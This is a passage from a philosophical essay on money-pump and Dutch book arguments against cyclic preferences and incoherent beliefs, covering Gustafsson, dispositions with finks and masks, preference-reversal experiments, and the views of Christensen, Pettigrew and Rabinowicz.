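Gustafsson rejects that view of origins. Hardly anyone thinks a given person could die in only one way, and he sees no reason to treat births differently if the fundamental laws of physics are the same in both directions of time. His reply may be correct, but it is odd that he needs it. People who rank the three populations in a cycle would do so for the same reasons whether or not the view he rejects is true, yet he has a money-pump argument against them only if it is false.

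### A benefactor who pays for cycles

An eccentric millionaire could give $1,000 to anyone with cyclic preferences and nothing to anyone else. People with cyclic preferences would then do better than people with coherent ones. If doing worse in one possible situation were enough to condemn a set of preferences, we would have to condemn coherent preferences too, and every other set, because we could always invent someone who rewards people for not having it.

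Gustafsson's principle does not have this consequence, because it requires that the preferences force someone to violate a requirement of rationality. A coherent person who meets the millionaire gets no money, but makes no bad choice, because there is nothing to choose. Hájek reports a similar example that David Christensen used against practical readings of Dutch book arguments. In it, the police torture anyone whose beliefs violate probability theory. The torture would be an excellent reason to avoid such beliefs, but it would not show that anything is wrong with them as beliefs. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen treats vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of a defect in a person's beliefs that would exist even if there were no bookmaker.

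The case does confirm Parfit's point that cyclic preferences can be good to have. Suppose the millionaire offers a pill that produces them, and someone takes it, collects the $1,000 and later pays the dean $20. Taking the pill was sensible, since they are $980 better off. But Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, rejects the view that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was best to acquire, because it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. If Parfit is right, the $980 gain does not show that paying the dean was rational, or that the preferences behind the payment are rational.

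Someone deciding what to do has no reason to plan for one of the millionaire and the dean and ignore the other, since both are remote possibilities. A practical case against cyclic preferences would have to show that people like the dean are more common than people like the millionaire, or that they take more money than the millionaire gives away. They probably are more common, because people are more likely to try to take money than to give it away for no reason. But that is an empirical claim, and the mere possibility of a money pump doesn't support it.

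### Infinite series of offers

The principle covers every possible situation, including some very strange ones. Suppose a woman with coherent preferences holds contract A, and a trader offers her a dollar, then another, and so on without end, with each offer taking half as long as the one before. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay a dollar of her own.

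Each dollar looks worth taking, but if she takes them all, she ends up paying for a contract she could have kept for free. Yet there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less. If her preferences forced her to do this, the principle would rule out coherent preferences as well as cyclic ones. As Hájek jokes, anyone who violates the probability calculus will die, but so will everyone else, so this is no reason to obey it. An argument from exploitability must also show that at least some people who obey the rule are safe.

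Gustafsson tries to supply it with a proof by contradiction. Suppose rationality required the woman to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would predict that accepting would lead her to accept the rest and lose a dollar. Refusing would leave her with the contract and no loss, so she should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. To show that it doesn't even permit this, he adds a more cautious form of backward induction, which forbids an option if choosing it could rationally lead to a result worse than every result that could rationally follow the alternative. This resembles his precaution rule for preferential gaps, and people who reject that rule may not want to rely on this one.

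In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne reached the opposite conclusion. They held that if the woman can neither bind herself to a plan nor influence her later choices, she must accept every offer. Hájek describes another of their cases, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Eve wants most of all to stay, and then to have as much apple as possible. She does better to take any given piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway. But if she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and God expels her.

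Eve reasons like Jones, who swapped ice cream until she had paid to get back what she started with. But Jones has cyclic preferences and can be exploited in just three swaps, while Eve's preferences are coherent and exploiting her takes infinitely many pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne infer that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book, because someone can consistently judge each bet in an infinite package favourable and the whole package unfavourable.

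If they are right about the woman with the contract, Gustafsson has to restrict his principle, perhaps to situations with finitely many choices. That would preserve the argument against the candidate, whose pump has three offers. But if some possible situations are too strange to count against anyone's preferences, his critics will ask why the same isn't true of a dean who knows a stranger's exact ranking of three contracts and presents them in the right order. Gustafsson would have to reply that the dean creates difficulties only for people whose preferences are already disordered, while infinite series create them for everybody.

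Gustafsson only sketches an account of what the woman should do instead, which is to walk away with the contract and no extra money. Any reason for taking some of the dollars would support either taking all of them, which is disastrous, or stopping at some particular number. But nothing is special about that number, so she would have no reason to stop when she reached it. She might do better by refusing each offer with some tiny probability, which would almost certainly make her stop eventually, but then she might be tempted to roll the dice again.

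Most people would take a few hundred dollars and leave. Gustafsson can't easily recommend this, because he denies that having made a plan is a reason to carry it out. So the woman with coherent preferences would benefit from the same resoluteness he doesn't allow the candidate.

Wherever she stops, she could have had more, so she cannot avoid giving up a sure gain. Gustafsson therefore does not treat every choice of a worse result over a better one as a sign of irrationality. He condemns exploitation, in which someone pays for what they could have kept by refusing every offer. The textbook *Risk* instead faulted the choice of a dominated strategy, and by that standard the woman would be at fault whatever she did.

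### A repair that is not worth making

Suppose a Londoner ranks three jobs in a cycle and would lose £60 if she met an employer like the dean. The chance of this happening during her career is 1 in 1,000, so her expected loss is 6p. To get rid of the cycle, she would have to rethink what she wants from a job, and she would pay 10p to avoid doing that. Since this is more than her expected loss, she should leave her preferences alone.

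This calculation only requires her preferences about small sums of money to be coherent, and they can be even if her preferences among jobs are cyclic. Its result is also easy to reverse. The repair is worth its cost if the chance of meeting the employer is greater than 1 in 600, or if the loss at the original odds is more than £100. If a pump could take £1 million from her, a chance of more than 1 in 10 million would be enough, though few cyclic preferences would persist at such prices.

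How much an agent loses to a money pump may also depend on how many exploiters there are. Nathalie Etchart suggested in 2002 that competition among exploiters would bring the price down. Gustafsson replies that each exploiter would earn less but their victims would still lose money. The Londoner would also be more likely to meet an exploiter if there were more of them. Her chance of being exploited and the amount she would lose affect whether she should spend the 10p. Similarly, an AI system is under less pressure to lose a preference cycle in training if exploitation is unlikely. But by the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, the Londoner's preferences are irrational however unlikely she is to be exploited.

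Both verdicts can be correct because one is about her ranking of the three jobs and the other is about whether to spend 10p. They would conflict only if rationality required people to remove every irrational attitude, however much money or effort that took, and Gustafsson's principle does not imply that. For example, someone might believe that a distant cousin turns forty in 2026 and also that the cousin was born before 1980. These beliefs are inconsistent, but if nothing depends on the cousin's age, ringing up to ask would be a waste of time.

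A critic may ask in what sense the Londoner is irrational if she has no reason to fix the cycle in her preferences. Someone who thinks that being rational just means serving one's own ends well will find no fault in her, since leaving the cycle alone serves her ends best. Gustafsson has to say that preferences can be defective in themselves, as inconsistent beliefs can, even when they serve a person well. Both sides accept the sum of 6p, so it cannot settle their disagreement.

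If she ever met the employer and realised what he was, she would stand to lose £60 almost for certain, and the 10p repair would be well worth paying for. If she can make the repair on the spot, she has even less reason to make it in advance.

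## Preferences that give way when they are tested

Suppose the Londoner repairs her ranking of the three jobs whenever someone tries to exploit it. No employer ever collects the £60, and an observer who tried to money-pump her would never see her complete a cycle. So one could doubt that she had cyclic preferences at all. Whether she did depends on what a preference is, and on whether anyone can have a disposition that disappears as soon as something triggers it.

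A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking. On the simplest analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. By that standard, the Londoner is not disposed to pay an exploiter, because she wouldn't pay one.

### Finks and masks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several counterexamples to this analysis, including one that C. B. Martin published in 1994. A live wire normally conducts electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a device makes the wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct electricity if touched. Philosophers call such a device a fink.

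David Lewis amended the analysis in 1997 to deal with finks. On his version, the wire is live because it has some intrinsic property, such as free electrons, that would combine with the touch to produce a current if the wire kept the property long enough. The Londoner passes this test too, because she would pay if she kept her present state of mind until the offers were over. She is therefore disposed to pay even though she never will.

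Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different case, in which a fragile glass sits in protective packing. The packing would keep a blow from breaking the glass, but it does not change the glass itself. Johnston called such protection a mask. Lewis's amendment does not seem to help here, because the glass would keep its structure throughout and still not break.

Agents can be masked as well as finked. In *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, drmaciver describes a person who stops trading in something when they notice a money pump. This person need not change their ranking, so they resemble the packed glass, as do the agents with protective rules discussed earlier. drmaciver defines your static preferences as those a perfect copy of you would report before vanishing, so that no memory of the question remains. Your dynamic preferences are the ones you show when you remember the earlier questions.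 A person's static preferences could be cyclic even if their dynamic preferences never are.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Likewise, the wary trader would be disposed to pay only when he fails to notice the pump. The usual objection is that an object's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself. An identical glass with no packing is surely fragile, so the packed one must be fragile too.

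That objection doesn't apply to the trader. The packing is outside the glass, but his wariness is part of his mind, so an exact copy of him would be just as wary. If he relied on a lawyer to watch for pumps, a copy without the lawyer would pay. There is therefore a good case that an agent protected by its own vigilance is not exploitable. Such an agent can still have cyclic preferences, because each preference concerns only two options. The trader might choose C over A one year, B over C the next and A over B the year after, each time dealing with a different person, none of whom has met the others.

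### A disposition to choose or to rank

On one account, to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A when those are the options. An agent that never chooses A over B may lack the preference, or a fink or mask may be hiding it. To tell which, we have to ask what the agent would choose if its present state lasted and nothing interfered. If it still wouldn't choose A, then on this account it doesn't prefer A to B.

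drmaciver points out that choosing between two things you don't have differs from swapping one you have for the other. People are often reluctant to give up what they have, and if they are reluctant enough, preferences that form a cycle among options they don't have may not form one when they have to swap. The candidate might prefer contract C to contract A when he has neither, but refuse to trade A for C once he has A. The dean could get around this by withholding contract A until the end of the Upfront Money Pump, so that the candidate never has to give up a contract.

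If a preference is instead a disposition to form a mental ranking, as Gustafsson holds, an agent can show it every time it compares the options, even if it never chooses between them. On this account, the wary trader still has cyclic preferences, because he ranks C above A while he refuses the swap. This is a problem for anyone who tests language models by recording their choices, because choices alone may give no evidence of such a cycle.

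Finks can affect rankings too, because comparing two options may change how someone ranks them. On Gustafsson's account, if comparing A with C always made the Londoner put A first, she never preferred C to A. But suppose she puts C first when she thinks about those two jobs alone, and changes her mind only when she remembers that she also prefers A to B and B to C. Gustafsson's definition concerns comparisons of two options, so it implies that her preferences were cyclic.

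### Holding the preferences fixed

Money-pump arguments assume that an agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. In 1993 Paul Anand, Sven Ove Hansson and Robert Nozick each objected that agents must be free to revise their preferences. Gustafsson agrees that revising a preference need not be irrational, but he denies that this shows the original cyclic preferences were rational. Hansson suggested that the appearance of new options changes the agent's preferences, but Gustafsson's agents know the whole series of offers in advance, so no new options appear.

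This assumption resembles Lewis's condition that the wire keep its free electrons. Gustafsson works out what a ranking commits someone to by asking what would happen if they kept it. His conclusion is about the ranking itself. If it were that the Londoner will lose money, the argument would beg the question, because she won't keep the ranking. But another person could have the same ranking and keep it while paying, and by the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability this is enough to make the ranking irrational for both of them. The argument isn't circular, but it faults the Londoner's preferences for a loss that only someone less willing to change them could suffer.

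The assumption also helps Gustafsson against an objection from Brian Hedden, who compares a person's successive choices to the moves of two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two rational players can end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. Gustafsson answers that the two players want different things, whereas the candidate wants the same things at every offer and ought to be able to coordinate with himself. This answer doesn't apply when preferences change between offers. Someone who prefers A on Monday and C on Tuesday could pay for a swap and then pay to reverse it on Wednesday, even though their ranking was coherent on each day.

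If people can choose to revise their preferences, Gustafsson treats revision like the candidate's lawyer, as an extra option that they might pay to avoid. The Londoner would pay 10p to avoid rethinking her ranking, so an exploiter who asked her for 5p would get it. This reply doesn't work if her cyclic preferences give way without any decision on her part, because she then has no such option to avoid. Gustafsson can then only ask what would happen if they didn't give way.

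### Cycles or changes of mind

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, the best-known attempt to find cycles in people's choices, used five gambles. Across the series, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He expected people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and take the better odds. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each student chose between every pair 20 times over several weeks, and at the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. Most of the eight showed the cycle he had predicted.

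Tversky selected his participants for this tendency, so his result is little evidence of how common cycles are. The students also didn't always choose the same way, so their cycles appeared only in their most frequent choices. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that such data need not come from cyclic preferences. Suppose someone's ranking of three gambles varies with their mood, and they hold each of the three rankings behind the democrat's majority cycle a third of the time. They will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three, although they never have a cyclic ranking. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that much of the evidence was consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

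A similar case in the literature on dispositions is called a mimic. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a bystander who hates styrofoam would tear it apart on hearing the noise. Changing moods could likewise mimic cyclic preferences, and a seller who caught the person in the right moods could charge for each swap. But the loss would not come from any ranking the person had at a particular time, so Gustafsson's argument would not count against any of their rankings.

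The dispute affects more than expected utility theory. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) note that many rival theories of how people make risky choices also assume transitivity.

### What people do after losing money

Psychologists have found a more regular inconsistency by asking people to price bets as well as choose between them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets of about equal average value. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern known as a preference reversal. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions in their paper.

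| Participants | Price they gave | Payment | Safe bet chosen, long shot priced higher | Long shot chosen, safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Not linked to the bets | 83% of safe choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Not linked to the bets | 51% of safe choices | 27% of long-shot choices |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Winnings of $0.80 to $8 | 56% of safe choices | 11% of long-shot choices |

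In the third experiment, participants saw each bet or pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. The reversals persisted, so carelessness is unlikely to explain them all. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. If so, a reversal comes from two ways of judging a bet, and the person may have no single ranking behind both.

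Lichtenstein interviewed one student about a pair of these bets. He had chosen the safe bet three times out of three and priced it at 400 points, but he priced the long shot at 550. She sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and bought that back for 401. This left him 149 points down with neither bet. According to the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, he noticed the loss as it happened and agreed that his answers were inconsistent. He said he might change something, most likely the 550. But to remove the inconsistency he would have had to price the long shot at 399 or less, and he didn't think it was worth that little to him. He also wouldn't have been happier playing the long shot than the safe bet. He saw the problem but changed neither judgement, at least during the interview.

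Experimenters have also run such pumps systematically. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien brought arbitrage into the study of reversals in *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985). In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu put people whose prices and choices conflicted through cycles of trades that lost them money. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that these people quickly learned to give answers nobody could exploit, and kept doing so in new tasks of the same kind.

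Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carried over to hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could take any money. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by using made-up examples to explain money pumps to people, so an actual loss wasn't necessary.

Inconsistency lasts longer when nobody exploits it. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without any arbitrage. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not fade. They tested the idea that markets correct only costly mistakes. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to someone who bids $7 for it. If the market price is $6, she pays a dollar more than the mug is worth to her and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $8, she doesn't buy it and gets no evidence that her bid was too high.

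Even when reversals become rarer, people may not have corrected them. Loomes and colleagues describe how traders tend to move their prices toward earlier market prices, even when those contain no relevant information. In auctions that tend to produce low selling prices, this lowers people's prices for long shots more than their prices for safe bets, which have less room to vary. Reversals then become rarer without anyone having noticed an inconsistency.

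Loomes and colleagues also doubt that many people meet an open money pump outside the laboratory, except in confidence tricks. People probably resist those with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. Such rules hide inconsistent preferences without correcting them, so the inconsistency could last a lifetime.

It is also uncertain how much of the inconsistency lies in people's preferences. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined existing experiments and found that when the incentives rewarded truthful answers, a model of stable preferences with random error fitted the data as well as any model could. If they are right, the experiments with such incentives give little reason to think the participants' preferences were unstable.

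### Money that nobody has taken

In 2011, the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a money pump index to measure how much an exploiter could extract from a shopper's inconsistent purchases. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a simple example of such a pump. In one week, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears. The next week, the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear. She spends $5 each week, but would have spent $4 each week if she had bought the two baskets in the opposite order. A trader who knew her plans could sell her the basket she wanted each week and buy the other one, both at market prices. Over the two weeks, the trader would make $2 and end with the same stock.

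Echenique, Lee and Shum average the amount that could be extracted over the possible trading cycles, while Lanier and colleagues calculate the most that anyone could extract in total. When Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to household food purchases, they found many inconsistencies, but most involved small amounts of money. Using a statistical test that allowed for error, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational.

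The trader may need less information than the example suggests. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in the long run, someone who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can extract as much per period as someone who foresees every purchase. But they take the shopper's behaviour as given, just as Gustafsson takes preferences as given, so their result doesn't show how long she would keep buying after noticing the trader's profit.

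A positive total also doesn't prove that her preferences are inconsistent. The shopper in the example buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive that week, which would make sense if she were using old prices. Lanier and colleagues show that a shopper with a perfectly good utility function can look exploitable because she misperceives prices in this way. Her preferences would have been consistent all along, and she would change what she bought once someone showed her the right prices.

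### Whether there was a fault before the test

There was nothing wrong with the misinformed shopper's preferences, and the same may be true of people who set their prices by mistake or whose changing moods only looked like a cycle. The Londoner is different if she really did rank the jobs in a cycle when comparing them two at a time, and gave up that ranking because she saw where it led. The conflict that led her to change existed before any employer exposed it. Someone who notices that two of their beliefs are inconsistent and drops one did have inconsistent beliefs before, and Gustafsson can say the same about the Londoner's preferences.

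Her critics should still consider her readiness to change when they judge her overall. Someone who corrects a cycle as soon as it matters reasons better than someone who pays and keeps the cycle, even if their rankings were equally faulty beforehand. If her preferences changed for some other reason, such as a new interest in teaching, the fact that she escaped the pump is no evidence of whether her old preferences were irrational.

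One way to test whether a preference cycle was corrected is to ask again after the exploiter has gone. If the cycle returns whenever it is safe, it was hardly corrected, just as a wire that a fink switches off only for a moment will be live again afterwards. The people who had lost money to experimenters stayed more consistent in hypothetical tasks where nobody could exploit them, but mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. Cherry and Shogren found that people also priced unlikely wins lower outside tasks of this kind, so they may have learned to distrust long shots rather than to keep their prices in line with their choices.

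## Exploitability as a sign of irrationality

If the Londoner's ranking was faulty before any employer tested it, the fault can't be the loss of money itself. Many defenders of Dutch books and money pumps accept this. They treat the loss as a symptom of the fault, which can exist even if the symptom never appears. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who introduced the Dutch book argument in 1926, and it is easiest to understand in the case of beliefs.

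### A small Dutch book

Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*. Joachim is 60 per cent confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 per cent confident that she is an astrophysicist. She can't be both without being an astrophysicist, so he should be at least as confident that she is an astrophysicist as that she is both.

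A £100 bet on a claim pays £100 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If Joachim's prices match his confidence, he will buy a bet on "A and B" for anything under £60 and sell a bet on A for anything over £30. A bookmaker sells him the bet on "A and B" for £50 and buys the bet on A from him for £40.

| What is true | Bet on "A and B", bought for £50 | Bet on A, sold for £40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
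| A and B | +£50 | −£60 | −£10 |
| A but not B | −£50 | −£60 | −£110 |
| Not A | −£50 | +£40 | −£10 |

Joachim loses at least £10 whatever Sarah does, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about her. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose prices obey the probability calculus.

Joachim's beliefs could also make him money. If a careless bookmaker bought the bet on "A and B" from him for £70 and sold him the bet on A for £20, Joachim would gain at least £50. Hájek has called this kind of arrangement a Czech book. This possible gain is awkward for anyone who faults Joachim because his beliefs might lose him money, but not for someone who thinks the loss is only a symptom of the clash between his prices, since a sure gain reveals the same clash.

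### Putting two values on one thing

Ramsey complained that a person like Joachim would choose differently depending on how someone presented the options. A bet on A always pays the same as a bet on "A and B" together with a bet on "A but not B". Joachim values the bet on A at £30 and the bet on "A and B" at £60. The bet on "A but not B" can't be worth less than nothing, because its owner never has to pay anything. He therefore seems to value the same payments at £30 under one description and at least £60 under another.

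Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different values at once, when those values guide choice. Brian Skyrms similarly treats the laws of probability as conditions for valuing a bet the same way however it is described. David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, said that the victim of a Dutch book has contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction, and that this is irrational whether or not it is risky. On all these views, Joachim has the fault even if he never meets a bookmaker or always refuses to bet.

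Schick objects that a person need not value a package of bets at the sum of its parts. This does little to help Joachim, who values a bet on A at half as much as a bet on "A and B", even though the bet on A pays out whenever the other does. We can see his mistake without adding any values together. The objection is stronger for someone who is 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain, because that person's two prices conflict only when added together.

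A more serious difficulty is that some people who are open to a sure loss don't put two values on the same thing. Susan Vineberg's Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Dutch book arguments gives the example of someone who isn't fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard that anyone has proved it. If they are 90 per cent confident, they will sell a £100 bet on the theorem for £91 and are certain to lose £9. But they have put only one value on the bet, and missing a mathematical truth is not the same as contradicting oneself. Hájek raises a similar doubt about people who don't notice that two sentences are logically equivalent, and asks whether this is a sin of commission or only of omission.

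### Beliefs that never lead to a bet

Ramsey and Skyrms explain the fault as an inconsistency in how a person values bets. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), Christensen finds this implausible. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences, and so would never bet on anything. If such an agent thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs. It would be a strain to blame preferences the agent might develop one day.

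Christensen's own version of the argument uses three assumptions.

1. Other things being equal, a degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair. Someone who is two-thirds confident in a claim should regard it as fair to stake $200 on it against a bookmaker's $100. They might still have good reasons not to bet, such as a dislike of risk.
2. If anyone could work out how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, without knowing any facts about the world, then something is wrong with those odds.
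3. If one set of beliefs sanctions all the odds in such a set, then something is wrong with the beliefs.

Joachim's beliefs sanction as fair a price of £60 for the bet on "A and B" and £30 for the bet on A, and these can't both be fair. By Christensen's standard, he is at fault even if he has never thought about betting. Christensen thinks Dutch books give intuitive support to the idea that the probability calculus does for degrees of belief what logical consistency does for ordinary beliefs, though he doesn't claim to have a "knock-down proof" of this.

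### Pettigrew's six readings

Pettigrew argues that every Dutch book argument fails because of how it links belief to choice. Each argument depends on two premises. The first is that a degree of belief leads to certain bets. The second is that beliefs are irrational if, through this link, they lead someone to choose a dominated series of bets. Pettigrew considers six ways of understanding the link and claims that none makes both premises true.

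Pettigrew follows Christensen in denying that confidence is linked to betting by metaphysical necessity. If it were, anyone who refused to pay £50 for the bet on "A and B" would not be 60 per cent confident in it, and a sure loss would count strongly against the agent. Someone who is confident that their partner loves them will probably bet on it, but they will also feel joy and plan to spend more time together. Any one of these connections can fail while the others hold. Joachim's case already involves such a failure, since confidence in "A and B" normally brings at least as much confidence in A. He would also escape every Dutch book if his 30 per cent confidence led him to buy bets on A but never to sell them, and we would still say that he was 30 per cent confident. For the same reason, Pettigrew denies that the laws of nature force people to bet as they believe.

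A third possibility is that beliefs only make the bets very likely. Pettigrew finds this plausible, but thinks we can then infer little about the beliefs from a sure loss. His example is the person with 1,000 beliefs, who suffers the sure loss only about once in 23,000 times. This helps Joachim much less, since his loss requires only two bets. If he is 99 per cent likely to make each bet, he would make both about 98 times in 100. The person with 1,000 beliefs may also seem nearly rational because their mistake is tiny, however often it leads to a loss. Their degrees of belief add up to 1,000/1,001, so with £1 bets they would lose about a tenth of a penny.

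Pettigrew's other objection to this reading does apply to Joachim. The man who ate mud and leaves whenever he fell in love responded irrationally to love, and Joachim's fault might likewise lie in how he responds to his beliefs rather than in the beliefs themselves.

To rule that out, a defender can say that rationality requires people to bet as they believe (the fourth reading), or at least permits it (the fifth). Pettigrew thinks both readings are self-defeating, because a successful argument would require Joachim to correct his beliefs before he bets.

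On the last reading, each belief gives Joachim some reason to make the corresponding bet, but other considerations can defeat that reason. Pettigrew accepts this link but denies that a sure loss would then show irrationality. Suppose you believe that a car is two years old and that it has done 200,000 miles. The first belief is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and the second is a reason to sell it for £500 as soon as you own it. Acting on both would cost you £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with believing both.

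Pettigrew extends the argument to money pumps. Someone who prefers one option to another will typically pay a little to get it, and will also hope to get it and fear getting the other. He sees no reason to treat the payment as more essential to the preference than the hope or the fear.

### Does Christensen's version survive?

Pettigrew's charge of self-defeat does little to undermine Christensen's view. Suppose someone believes that a shop is open and also believes that it is closed. Their beliefs imply a contradiction, but rationality requires them to give up one of the beliefs, not to believe the contradiction. Similarly, Joachim's beliefs can sanction two prices that can't both be fair, even if he ought to change those beliefs before using either price.

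The car is a harder test, because sanctioning a price "other things being equal" is close to giving a reason that other considerations can defeat. But a buyer who considers both the car's age and its mileage can arrive at one price while keeping both beliefs. Joachim can't make his prices consistent without changing his confidence in at least one of the two claims. The bet on "A and B" depends only on whether "A and B" is true, and his confidence in that claim should already take account of everything he knows. This is a good reason to think the fault is in his beliefs.

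But anyone could have given that reason without mentioning bets. Joachim's beliefs clash because "A and B" entails A. The bets make the clash vivid, but they may not persuade someone who doesn't already think the clash matters.

Vineberg points out that beliefs don't sanction prices by themselves, because a fair price also depends on how much someone values money. According to her, Christensen responded in 2004 by restricting his argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each extra pound as much as the last. He argued that incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, and therefore in everyone. Vineberg replies that this shows at most that the beliefs are defective when combined with a simple agent's preferences. Maher (1997), in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments*, had already rejected Christensen's argument and similar ones.

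Brian Hedden noticed in 2013 that the link between beliefs and fair prices also assumes part of what a Dutch book argument has to prove. Suppose someone is 30 per cent confident that it will rain and 30 per cent confident that it won't. According to the link, £30 is a fair price for a £100 bet on rain. But given this person's beliefs, the bet offers a 30 per cent chance of gaining £70 and a 30 per cent chance of losing £30, an expected gain of £12, so £30 is too low to be fair. The fair price matches their confidence only if their confidence in rain and in no rain adds up to 100 per cent, as the probability calculus requires.

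Vineberg accepts the more modest conclusion that if someone's degrees of belief do guide how they value bets, a Dutch book reveals a defect in how they value them. That applies to Joachim, even if nobody ever offers him a bet, as long as he values bets in line with his confidence. It doesn't apply to Christensen's agents with no preferences. Their beliefs seem likely to be irrational, but we need something other than a Dutch book to show it.

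### Losing money with nothing wrong

Exploitability is a more useful sign of irrationality if rational people aren't exploitable. Rabinowicz questions whether it meets this standard, using a principle called Reflection that Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984. Reflection says that your current confidence in a claim, on the supposition that your future confidence in it will be x, should be x. Suppose a woman fears that someone will brainwash her into being too sceptical about a claim. She now thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will be only 50 per cent confident in it tomorrow, but that the claim would still be 75 per cent likely to be true in that case. A bookmaker offers her three bets.

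1. Today, she pays £1 for a bet that pays £5 if her confidence falls to 50 per cent.
2. Today, she pays £15 for a bet that pays £20 if the claim is true. She gets her £15 back if her confidence doesn't fall.
3. Tomorrow, if her confidence has fallen, she receives £10 and must pay £20 if the claim is true.

Each bet is fair by her degrees of belief when he offers it. If her confidence doesn't fall, she loses £1 on the first bet. If it falls, she makes £4 on the first bet but in effect sells back for £10 what she bought for £15, so she again loses £1 overall.

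Foresight may not protect her. Suppose the bookmaker adds a few pence to each bet so that it is slightly better than fair, and will offer the third bet whatever she does today. She can predict that she will accept the third bet if her confidence falls. Taking the first two bets then improves her prospects slightly, so she takes them and ends up with a sure loss. Yet her present beliefs seem reasonable, since it would be foolish to trust an opinion she expects to get from brainwashing. Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability alone doesn't prove irrationality. We also have to ask whether the person has good grounds for their attitudes, and cyclic preferences may have good grounds when people compare options in several respects.

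He acknowledges that one might resist the comparison, because the woman expects her judgement to deteriorate and someone with cyclic preferences doesn't. Christensen's discussion of changing beliefs helps to explain why this difference matters. He imagines going out to dinner with his department. He is 90 per cent confident that he will enjoy the meal if they go to the restaurant Thong Thai, but he has a rule of lowering his confidence to 80 per cent if he learns they are going there. A bookmaker could wait for the news and then exploit the change.

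But if Christensen regards 80 per cent as the reasonable response to the news, the bookmaker doesn't have to wait. He can offer two bets today, one at each level of confidence, both void if the department goes elsewhere. The first wins Christensen $10 if he enjoys his meal at Thong Thai and loses him $90 if he doesn't. The second loses him $20 if he enjoys it and wins him $80 if he doesn't. If the department goes there, Christensen loses $10 whether or not he enjoys the meal. His opinions therefore conflict before he hears the news. The woman who fears brainwashing has no such conflict, because she doesn't endorse the opinion she may have tomorrow and would refuse the third bet today.

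The candidate in the dean's office is more like the diner. He has all three preferences at the first offer, and he doesn't regard any of them as a future lapse. He also differs from the married couple in an example from Rabinowicz, who own their property jointly. Suppose the wife prefers a boat to a piano and a piano to a caravan, while the husband prefers a caravan to a boat. A dealer can charge her to swap their piano for a boat, charge him to swap the boat for a caravan, and charge her again to get the piano back. Neither of them has cyclic preferences, and their loss shows only that they don't coordinate. The candidate's loss can't be explained this way, because all three preferences are his. But having them all at once is a fault only if something is wrong with the combination.

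### What is wrong with a cycle
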